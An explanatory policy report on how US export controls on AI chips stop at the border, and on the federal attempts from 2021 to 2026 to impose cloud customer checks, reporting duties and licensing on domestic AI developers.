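# US attempts to extend compute-based AI obligations from foreign buyers to domestic developers

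## Why chip export controls do not reach American developers

The United States restricts foreign sales of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips through export controls, which the Commerce Department administers. A company in Abu Dhabi may need an American licence before a supplier can ship it the processors that train large AI models, while a company in Texas can buy them from the same supplier without a licence and without reporting anything under export law. Since 2021, presidents, federal agencies, members of Congress and state legislatures have tried to impose domestic obligations, including identity checks on cloud companies' customers, licences for large training runs and compulsory reports to the government. Most of the federal attempts lapsed or never took effect, though in June 2026 Commerce applied its export powers by letter to an American developer, Anthropic.

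### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Anyone who knows the design of a model can estimate its training compute from two figures. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The second is the number of tokens, fragments of text usually a little shorter than a word, from which the model learns. Each token costs roughly six operations per parameter, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change, so

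training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with one trillion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes some 10^26 operations, the threshold that most US instruments use. (Some models use only a part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

An outsider can reach a similar figure by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that peak they achieve in practice and the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 20,000 of them work at 40 per cent of peak, together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and pass a total of 10^26 after about 145 days.

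Regulators like to use training compute for practical reasons. Developers know how much they plan to use before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet. Twenty thousand H100s cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Few companies design the chips or own data centres on this scale, so an agency has only a few to deal with. The weakness of training compute as a measure is that it only loosely predicts a model's abilities.

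Export law measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. It does not count training operations. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on how fast it is, where it goes and who will use it.

### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, carries out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A supplier first finds its product on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips are numbered 3A090 and computers containing them 4A090. It then checks the destination, the end user and the end use. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) explains that a semiconductor may need no authorisation for one country unless it is going to a restricted user, while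 the same item needs authorisation for another country whoever the buyer is. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a preset policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case judgement.

These controls apply only to certain events, which are defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations that sets their scope. An export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. A deemed export takes place inside the United States, when somebody releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, for example by letting that person inspect it or by explaining it aloud. The law treats the release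 as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* says the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information.

A sale of chips from a company in California to one in Texas is not an export, because nothing leaves the United States. It is not a reexport or in-country transfer either, because nothing moves between or within foreign countries. Nor is it a deemed export, because that rule covers technology and source code, and a chip is hardware. The EAR explicitly exclude moving items within the United States and its territories from exports, reexports and transfers. They also exclude passing technology or software to a person in the country who is not a foreign person. A company incorporated under US law is a U.S. person, according to the University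 of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*, so the Texan buyer could receive even the controlled design files. ECRA is hard to read more broadly, since the U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe an export in the same two ways, as a shipment out of the country or a release to a foreign person within it.

BIS has jurisdiction over the chips in Texas because every item in the United States is "subject to the EAR". That phrase defines only what BIS may regulate, and under the regulations, being subject to the EAR is distinct from requiring a licence. No licence requirement applies to these chips because there is no event to trigger one.

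Under these definitions, hardware is exported when it leaves the United States, whatever the nationality of its owner. The Texan subsidiary of a foreign company can therefore buy chips for a Texan data centre without an export taking place, whereas an American company that ships chips to its own data centre abroad is exporting them. ECRA also covers more than goods. Its statement of policy includes "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located", and BIS used this kind of control in October 2022. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes that the resulting restrictions on Americans applied even where no product subject to the EAR was involved. However, these restrictions concerned support for chip-making in China, so they do not apply to an American company training a model at home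 for its own use.

### The chip rules from 2022 to late 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The controls targeted China. In October 2023 BIS changed the technical test, dropping the speed at which chips exchange data and adding "performance density" so that buyers could not get the same computing power by combining more small chips. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), it also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries through which China might obtain chips, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent wherever they operate. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, while those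 for the UAE were generally subject to a presumption of approval.

The 2023 framework remains in place in late 2026, with additions. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide, never came into operation. In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, including third-party testing in the United States and a certificate that American customers have sufficient supply. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies from China,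 Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP is the capacity of about 750 H100s.

The data-centre control is the furthest BIS has gone towards regulating the use of chips rather than their movement, and its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the power to regulate remote access, and that the bill has not become law. Even if the courts uphold the whole rule, it covers only hardware sent to foreign countries, so it does not apply to a data centre in Texas.

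### Twenty thousand chips, two buyers

A supplier that wants to sell 20,000 H100s to a private company in the UAE for a new data centre needs a US export licence unless the final recipient and every end user have approval. The current terms come from a July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), in which BIS moved the country into a more trusted group but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. The approved recipients are UAE government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 (until 6 April 2027, unless BIS renews their status), and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

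For any other buyer, the supplier can apply for a licence, naming the parties and the intended use, or the buyer can ask to join the approved list. The Secretary of Commerce consults the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list. BIS looks at the applicant's capacity to comply with the rules and its past record.

The November rule also requires the supplier to obtain enough information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether Chinese interests own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses, or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The 20,000 chips amount to roughly 320 million TPP, so the operator would cross the limit by renting less than 4 per cent of its capacity to Chinese companies. A place on the approved list does not override the end-use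 controls in part 744 of the EAR, which include the new one. WilmerHale notes that BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use after delivery as an in-country transfer, for which the operator itself needs authorisation.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require no application or filing for a domestic chip purchase, such as one by a buyer in Texas. However, the supplier may not go ahead if it knows that the buyer means to export the chips unlawfully.

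| | UAE company without approval | Approved recipient in the UAE | Company in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before shipment | Required | Not required, if all end users have approval | Not required |
| Checks on the data centre's customers | Supplier must obtain evidence of them | Supplier must obtain evidence of them | None under the EAR |
| Paperwork | Licence application, electronic export filing, records for five years | Electronic export filing, records for five years | No export paperwork |
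| Later change of use | Needs authorisation if Chinese or other restricted companies receive more than 12 million TPP | Same | No authorisation while the chips stay in the country |
| What the government learns | Product, quantity, parties, end users and stated purpose | Product, quantity, value and recipient | Nothing through export law |

The federal government may still learn about the Texan cluster from company announcements, securities filings or the application for a grid connection. State laws passed since 2025 also require some large developers to make disclosures, but these requirements apply to models, not chip purchases.

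Under the November rule, a company headquartered in the United States can receive advanced chips in Malaysia without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. BIS therefore gets regular reports on an American company's new chips in Johor but not on the same company's new chips in Texas. BIS learns from export licensing who holds the hardware, but even the complete file on a foreign sale need not include a count of training operations or describe what the resulting model can do.

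### Possible domestic duties and their legal basis

Closing the gap could mean imposing any of several obligations, each of which requires its own legal power. A customer identification duty requires a seller or cloud company to establish who is buying or renting, and perhaps to pass the name on. A reporting duty requires the developer to tell the government about a training run or cluster, but the developer may go ahead without an answer. An audit duty requires an outside examiner to check whether the developer's reports are true. Licensing is by far the heaviest obligation because the developer must wait for permission, which an official can refuse.

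The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President regulate transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Its main powers cover transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act therefore suits a rule about the foreign customers of American cloud companies, but is poorly suited to regulating sales between two American companies.

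The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) applies even when no foreign party is involved. Section 705 allows the government to demand information from companies, and to inspect their books and premises, in order to administer the Act, which includes assessing the industries that national defence relies on. This section is the natural legal basis for a reporting duty and might support some inspection. How far it supports regular reports on AI training is contested, and because it only covers gathering information, it does not allow the government to forbid a training run.

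A new statute is the secure basis for licensing or for a standing system of independent audits. Congress could impose any of the four duties under its power over interstate commerce, and could choose the threshold, the agency and the penalties. ECRA, at least on its ordinary reading, cannot serve in place of such a statute because its licences concern exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

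### A deliberate limit or an omission

On one view, the lack of controls on American developers is not a gap, because export controls exist to keep certain goods from adversaries and an American developer is not one. ECRA's text supports this view. Its *Statement of policy* (govinfo) commits the United States to using export controls "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, or to further foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". Recent policy goes further and aims to protect domestic buyers. Exporters to China must certify that enough chips remain for American customers, and BIS presented the UAE's new status as compatible with building data centres in the United States. A control that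 burdened American buyers would work against that aim.

People who hold the opposing view worry that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody make a biological weapon or could act outside its operators' control. The developer's nationality matters much less for these risks. A model trained in Texas can be stolen or misused by the developer's customers, and anyone can get it if the developer publishes it. These critics object that the government built a detailed system for watching chips abroad but has nothing comparable for the country where many of the most capable models are trained. They can make this objection without claiming that Congress drafted ECRA badly.

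The first view is plainly right about what ECRA is for, but it does not answer the second, which is about what the law as a whole ought to cover. Even so, the second view does not justify domestic chip licensing. Licensing officials examine who receives the hardware, while someone worried about capabilities wants to know what a developer has trained and how the model performed in tests. That concern supports placing duties on developers. The best argument for also monitoring hardware is modest, which is that an agency could use information about who controls the largest clusters to decide whom to question. Cloud companies already hold part of that information, because many developers rent their chips instead of buying them.

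## Customer checks by cloud providers, 2021 to 2026

Companies can also get around the chip controls by renting computing power over the internet, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for 20,000 H100s can open an account with a cloud provider, pay by the hour and train its model on the same chips in a data centre in Virginia. Because the chips do not move, nobody has exported them. The US government's main response was a customer identification duty based on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules used in banking.

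### An order about hackers

On the last full day of his first term, Trump (2021) signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers and does not mention AI. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, using them to steal data or threaten critical infrastructure, and moving to other servers before investigators could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers of American server capacity made the users even harder to trace.

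Commerce had 180 days to propose a rule but took three years. It asked for comments in September 2021, received 21, and issued the proposal on 29 January 2024.

By then President Biden had given the project a second purpose. Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110, his AI order of 30 October 2023, told Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used an American provider to train a large model with capabilities that could help in malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. (The order's reporting duty for American developers rested on a different statute, the DPA.)

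In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden reported the AI order to Congress under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), as a further step in addressing the cyber emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015. That legal basis probably explains why the cloud reports concern models useful to hackers, although the order also treats help with biological weapons as a serious risk.

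The AI order set an interim technical test, to apply until Commerce wrote its own. A model met it only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could have rented 20,000 H100s for about 145 days, long enough to pass 10^26 operations, without meeting the test, because their combined peak is only about 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

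### What the 2024 proposal required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one draft regulation. It covered every U.S. person that offers IaaS, including U.S. resellers, but not their foreign subsidiaries.

Each provider would have started by writing a Customer Identification Program describing how it collects, verifies and stores information about its customers. BIS would have required the program to suit the provider's size, products and risks rather than follow a single procedure, and a reseller could have adopted its supplier's program. Every year, the provider would have certified its program to Commerce and reported the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers, details of foreign accounts it had been unable to verify, and the tools it used to detect large training runs. Commerce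 could have demanded a copy of the program within ten days, required corrections and requested an audit.

Before opening an account, the provider would have had to establish whether the customer and its beneficial owners were U.S. persons. A beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would have had to collect foreign customers' and owners' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which they used the account. It would then have had to check these details, through documents or by other means, until it could reasonably believe that it knew who the customer was. Its programme would also have had to set out whether it would refuse, restrict, close or more closely monitor an account when the check failed. The provider would have had to keep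 records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

An American provider could work only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent programme. If it learned that a reseller was neglecting the checks, or making no honest effort to prevent malicious use, it had to start closing the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

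The AI provision would have required a provider to notify Commerce within 15 days of learning of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a covered model. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by declining to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted each report to include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, the type of AI chip, and the measures protecting the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy). The report also had to list security breaches from the past four years that had exposed model weights or source code. Foreign resellers would have sent the same information to their American supplier, which would have had to pass it on within 30 days of the transaction.

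In one of several examples BIS gave, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in credits for its own cloud. The American company has to report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. In another, an ordinary training job becomes reportable partway through because the provider learns that the model will be more capable than the parties assumed in the contract. The draft set no compute threshold. BIS left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules, which it could revise as the technology changed.

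Commerce would also have gained a power to bar customers, called "special measures" in both Trump's order and the draft. The Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying them to people who did. The Secretary could do the same for a country if a significant number of people there were involved. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary had to consult other departments and consider the effects on legitimate business and on American providers' ability to compete. A measure lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce published an extension. The draft was inconsistent about when a measure would begin. Under the preamble, it would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the regulation, providers did not have to act for 180 days.

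Providers that broke the rules faced civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA. Providers with an approved programme against abuse of their services could be exempted from the identity checks, but they still had to report large training runs.

The proposal would have given the government more information about the rental gap, but none of these provisions stopped a foreign company from training a large model as such. Commerce could not bar anyone without a finding of malicious cyber use. Unless Commerce had barred its whole country, a Chinese company that gave its real name and attacked nobody could have kept its 20,000 rented chips, and Commerce would at most have received a report.

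### Why American customers stayed outside

The paperwork fell on American cloud providers because Commerce could penalise them, whereas it could not easily compel a customer in Shenzhen to register. In keeping with IEEPA's foreign focus, Trump claimed authority for record-keeping "with respect to foreign transactions", which left out the providers' business with other American companies.

Domestic customers would still have faced one identity check. The provider would have had to use reasonable diligence to establish the identity of anyone who claimed to be a U.S. person, because foreign hackers could otherwise have evaded the rule by making that claim. Once the provider concluded that the customer and all its beneficial owners were U.S. persons, the rule would no longer have applied to the account. A laboratory in Texas could then have rented a cluster of any size and trained a model using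 more than 10^26 operations, and its provider would have had nothing to report unless the work was for a foreign client.

The definition of a U.S. person was also broad, including companies organised under American law and anyone located in the United States. Under Executive Order 13984, a Chinese engineer on a work visa in Austin could rent servers as a U.S. person, even though the same engineer is a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.

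### Schemes that would have covered domestic customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks based on how much compute a customer wanted. Government and industry would jointly set a threshold, high enough to exempt people who were not building the most capable models, and revise it over time. Above the threshold, providers would identify customers, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. A US developer planning a very large run would have faced the same checks as a foreign one. A foreign firm renting a few servers would have been exempt, although the 2024 proposal would have required providers to check it.

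They also saw a practical advantage in regulating rented compute. An export licence governs a chip until delivery, and after that the government has little control over it. A cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer receives and suspend access during a run.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) described a broader set of four roles for providers: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against those who break them. Verification matters most for domestic customers. If an American developer must report a training run to the government, the provider's records can be used to check the report. Enforcement would go further, because a provider could be told to cut off a domestic customer.

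Heim and colleagues argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. A provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. The run of 145 days on 20,000 H100s would be billed as about 70 million chip-hours. In that time the chips would perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or 10^26 at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. The provider cannot tell from the invoice alone whether the customer did one large training run, fifty small ones, or months of answering users' questions. The pattern of chip use and network traffic, which the provider can also see, can help to tell these workloads apart.

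Both schemes have holes. A developer that owns its data centre has no landlord to report it, and a customer that spreads its work over several providers may stay below the threshold at each. Their legal footing is also harder to find, since IEEPA could hardly support a general duty to identify American customers. (The Senate's licensing plans of 2023 and 2024 included KYC clauses of their own.)

### The objections

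In its published replies to criticism, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the comments of 2021, which it summarised in its proposal. Most of those commenters expected the checks to burden providers, and many wanted a flexible rule. BIS let each provider design its own programme and estimated the industry's annual cost at between about $270,000 and $171.7 million. The range was wide because BIS did not know how many firms the rule would cover. The low estimate assumed 25 providers, and the high one added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, though BIS admitted that most of them probably did not resell computing power.

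Even the high figure may be too low for the largest companies. BIS assumed that every firm, from a small reseller to the four companies that dominate the market, would have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year to check, at about 20 minutes each. It counted only new accounts, although the programme was also meant to cover existing customers. Running and updating the identification programmes made up 84 per cent of the high estimate, and reporting on AI training was a minor part.

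The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, objected to the draft's scope, saying that its definition of IaaS was incoherent. It also said that BIS had given too little guidance on what an adequate programme would contain, and that the rule did not account for how little some providers can learn about their customers. The complaint about scope is fair for AI, since the definition included proxy services and content delivery networks, which nobody uses to train large models. It is weaker for the rule's original purpose, because a hacker may well want a proxy. A provider that sells through resellers may never deal with the final user, but BIS made it responsible for the reseller's customer checks.

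Some commenters raised privacy concerns and wanted any rule to comply with the European Union's data protection law and California's consumer privacy law. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or exempt. It dropped the national identity numbers listed in Trump's order, which it judged burdensome and unnecessary, and required providers to limit access to staff who needed the records. Those changes help, but providers would still have held foreign customers' payment details and logs of when and from where they administered their accounts.

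Some commenters doubted that the checks would catch anyone, since capable attackers know how to avoid them. The obvious method is to use a shell company, because a company formed in Delaware is a U.S. person even if its owners live in Beijing. The draft would also have required the provider to look at those owners, and a foreign individual with 30 per cent of the shares would have brought the account under the rule. Five foreign owners with 20 per cent each would not have done so unless one of them exercised substantial control. The check also depended on the provider finding out who the real owners were. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but judged that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

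Commenters also feared that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, particularly if Commerce could cut off a whole country. BIS answered that the Secretary would weigh the competitive harm before imposing a measure. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. But they advised BIS to hold back the AI monitoring until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules.

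Their objection is hard to answer. Someone who wants to hide a training run from Commerce can rent chips in a country with no such rule, and the United States loses both the customer and the information. The identity checks are easier to justify without similar rules in allied countries, because they at least make American servers less convenient for people attacking American targets.

### What became of the proposal

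An agency normally responds to comments on a proposed rule when it issues the final one. FR Tracker's index entry for this proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), lists no final rule. The index is automated, so this is weak evidence, and it does not show whether Commerce has abandoned the project or only paused it. Either way, a proposed rule is not binding, so providers have no duty under this one to identify customers or report training runs.

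Commerce's draft rule drew on two executive orders. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require AI-training reports. The revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984, which Trump himself had issued and which the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) had listed among the amendments to the cyber emergency only days earlier. Commerce could therefore return to the identity checks under that order. The training reports would be harder to revive. Commerce could argue that Executive Order 13984 supports them, since the draft's formal list of authorities includes that order and omits 14110, but that order covers identity checks, customer records and special measures, not reports on what customers train.

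### The guidance of May 2025

BIS instead used its export powers. On 13 May 2025 it issued a policy statement on advanced chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for such a company and that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign provider might also need a licence if it knowingly used chips it already held for that purpose.

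The statement also covered Americans who knowingly support such training. BIS's controls on the activities of U.S. persons cover help to a foreign military-intelligence agency, so an American provider could break the law by renting out chips that stay in a data centre in the United States.

These controls, however, apply only if the provider knows about both the training and its military or weapons purpose. The guidance explained how existing controls could apply and created no general duty to identify customers. A provider that asked few questions might therefore know little, although it could not lawfully ignore warning signs. The controls would not normally have covered a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot in Virginia. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres no longer requires a military purpose, but it does not cover the Virginian cluster either.

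### The Remote Access Security Act

A House bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would reach that cluster by adding remote access to the events that ECRA covers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The use counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

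If the bill became law, the location of the chips would no longer determine whether Commerce could require a licence. It could require one before a company in Shenzhen logged in to H100s in Virginia, much as it now does before a supplier ships them to Shenzhen. ECRA's penalties would extend to people who provide forbidden access as well as those who obtain it. The definition covers even negligent access, though the bill would not change the standard for criminal liability.

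Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the measure as prohibiting foreign entities from remote access to controlled items without a licence. The bill sets no compute threshold and lists no chips, so Commerce could write a licensing rule that applies to every rented H100 or only to very large clusters. The Secretary would have to inform committees in both chambers about planned regulations, including the security risk and the likely economic effects, but the committees could not veto the regulations.

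The bill would give Commerce much more control over foreign customers than the 2024 proposal, which required providers to report a training run but let the customer continue it. It would add no control over American customers, because its definition covers only foreign persons. A Texan company that rents the same chips for its own model would need no licence. Providers would presumably have to establish which of their customers were foreign, using checks like those BIS had drafted two years earlier.

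The House committee approved the bill by 51 to 0 on 9 April 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* records that the full House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill then went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. That committee already had a companion bill, which Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August 2026, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still showed the House bill in committee.

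## Proposals to license large training runs and clusters, 2023 and 2024

The cloud rules would have left American developers free to train models of any size for their own use. Six proposals from 2023 and 2024 went further and would have required these developers to get the government's permission, or at least given an agency the power to stop them. Each proposal required a new Act of Congress.

### From Altman's testimony to a Senate bill

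On 16 May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above some threshold of capabilities (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Senator Lindsey Graham then described an agency that would issue and revoke licences, and Altman agreed, according to Pirate Wires (2023). The scheme would have exempted smaller open-source models. Altman said that a compute threshold would be the easiest to define, but that he would prefer one based on a model's capabilities.

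Senator Richard Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker were among the senators who supported a new federal agency for AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, instead urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses.

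Nine days later, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed Altman's call for licensing and extended it to data centres. Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. The paper proposed a new regulator that would issue two kinds of licence.

A developer would need a license to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. It would have to give notice before starting large training runs, check for dangerous capabilities, have the model tested internally and externally before release, and pass several checkpoints. Monitoring would continue after release.

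The data centre operator would need the other licence. Its conditions would include cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps compliance with export controls. The operator would also help the regulator confirm that developers held their own licences, and might have to report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. A developer could build its own data centre if it met the same standards. Microsoft's text applies the licence to data centres used for testing or deploying models, but the accompanying diagram includes training. Microsoft gave no number of operations for a threshold. It called compute an imperfect measure that better algorithms would soon undermine, and suggested using it only until regulators could define a threshold based on capabilities.

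In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published a framework. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), it would have required licences for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The second category did not depend on compute, so a face-recognition system that a small firm trained on a few dozen chips could have needed a licence. The senators had in effect combined IBM's approach with Altman's. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains that an independent oversight body would have audited companies and that private citizens could have sued over breaches of privacy, civil-rights violations and other harms.

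Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The framework never became law, and in 2025 the two senators introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete draft bill for Congress on 9 April 2024. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, complained in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that a critic of the emergency powers had overstated their duration as six months, when they would lapse after two unless the President approved them. No member of Congress had sponsored the draft when it appeared,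 according to a Politico report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The group published a successor in April 2025, which it presented as a set of testing requirements.

A week after the model bill, four senators from both parties, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, released a framework limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) describes it as federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. Sellers of large amounts of compute would report big purchases, developers would notify the government before training, and a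 developer would need a licence to release the finished model. The senators left open which agency should grant the licence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how people could lose control of advanced AI. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), it asked the senators to expand their list of threats to include autonomous systems that cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people operate them. The senators did not add them. They and Senator Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill on 19 December 2024, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which added radiological threats to the list and barred the new regulator from requiring tests for anything not on it.

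### What the December 2024 bill required

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with an authorised budget of $50 million and a head subject to Senate confirmation. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and the condition that a model be broadly capable or designed for a sensitive field. To be covered, a model also had to be "accessible to users in the United States".

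During training, developers would have had to follow federal standards on cybersecurity and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws). Before release, a developer would have run an evaluation designed by the office and submitted the results with a written notice. The office would have set a baseline for how far someone could get towards, for example, a chemical weapon without such a model, so that the evaluation could measure how much the model added. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and forbid the release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks.

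Strictly speaking, the bill created a veto rather than a licence. Under the bill, the office "may" review a model, so a developer would have needed no approval if the office did nothing. The ban on deployment applies only to a model that the office has already prohibited, and the text does not expressly require a developer to wait during a review. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap with regulations on timing, which the bill allowed but did not require.

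The hardware provisions were even lighter. The owner of a data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second would have had to report their name and the data centre's location. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have had to check customers under know-your-customer standards, but only "when transacting with foreign persons". Nobody would have needed permission to buy chips or build a cluster in the United States, but the Commerce Department would have learned where the largest clusters were.

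The Senate sent the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 to its Commerce Committee. That Congress ended fifteen days later, Romney retired, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct. It was the only one of the six proposals introduced as legislation.

OpenAI, too, moved on to other requests. In a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, it asked Congress to write recent state AI laws into federal law, stop states from regulating separately, and strengthen the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

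| Proposal | Who needs permission | Trigger | Agency | Main conditions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developer | Capabilities above a threshold, not yet defined | New agency | Safety requirements and testing | Loss of the licence |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Developer and data-centre operator | "Highly capable" model, with compute as a temporary test | New regulator | Notice of large runs, risk assessment, outside testing; security and customer checks at data centres | None specified |
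| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Developer | GPT-4-type model, or a model for high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | Risk management and audits | Private lawsuits |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Developer | Advanced AI | Dedicated new office | Permits and hardware monitoring | Civil liability |
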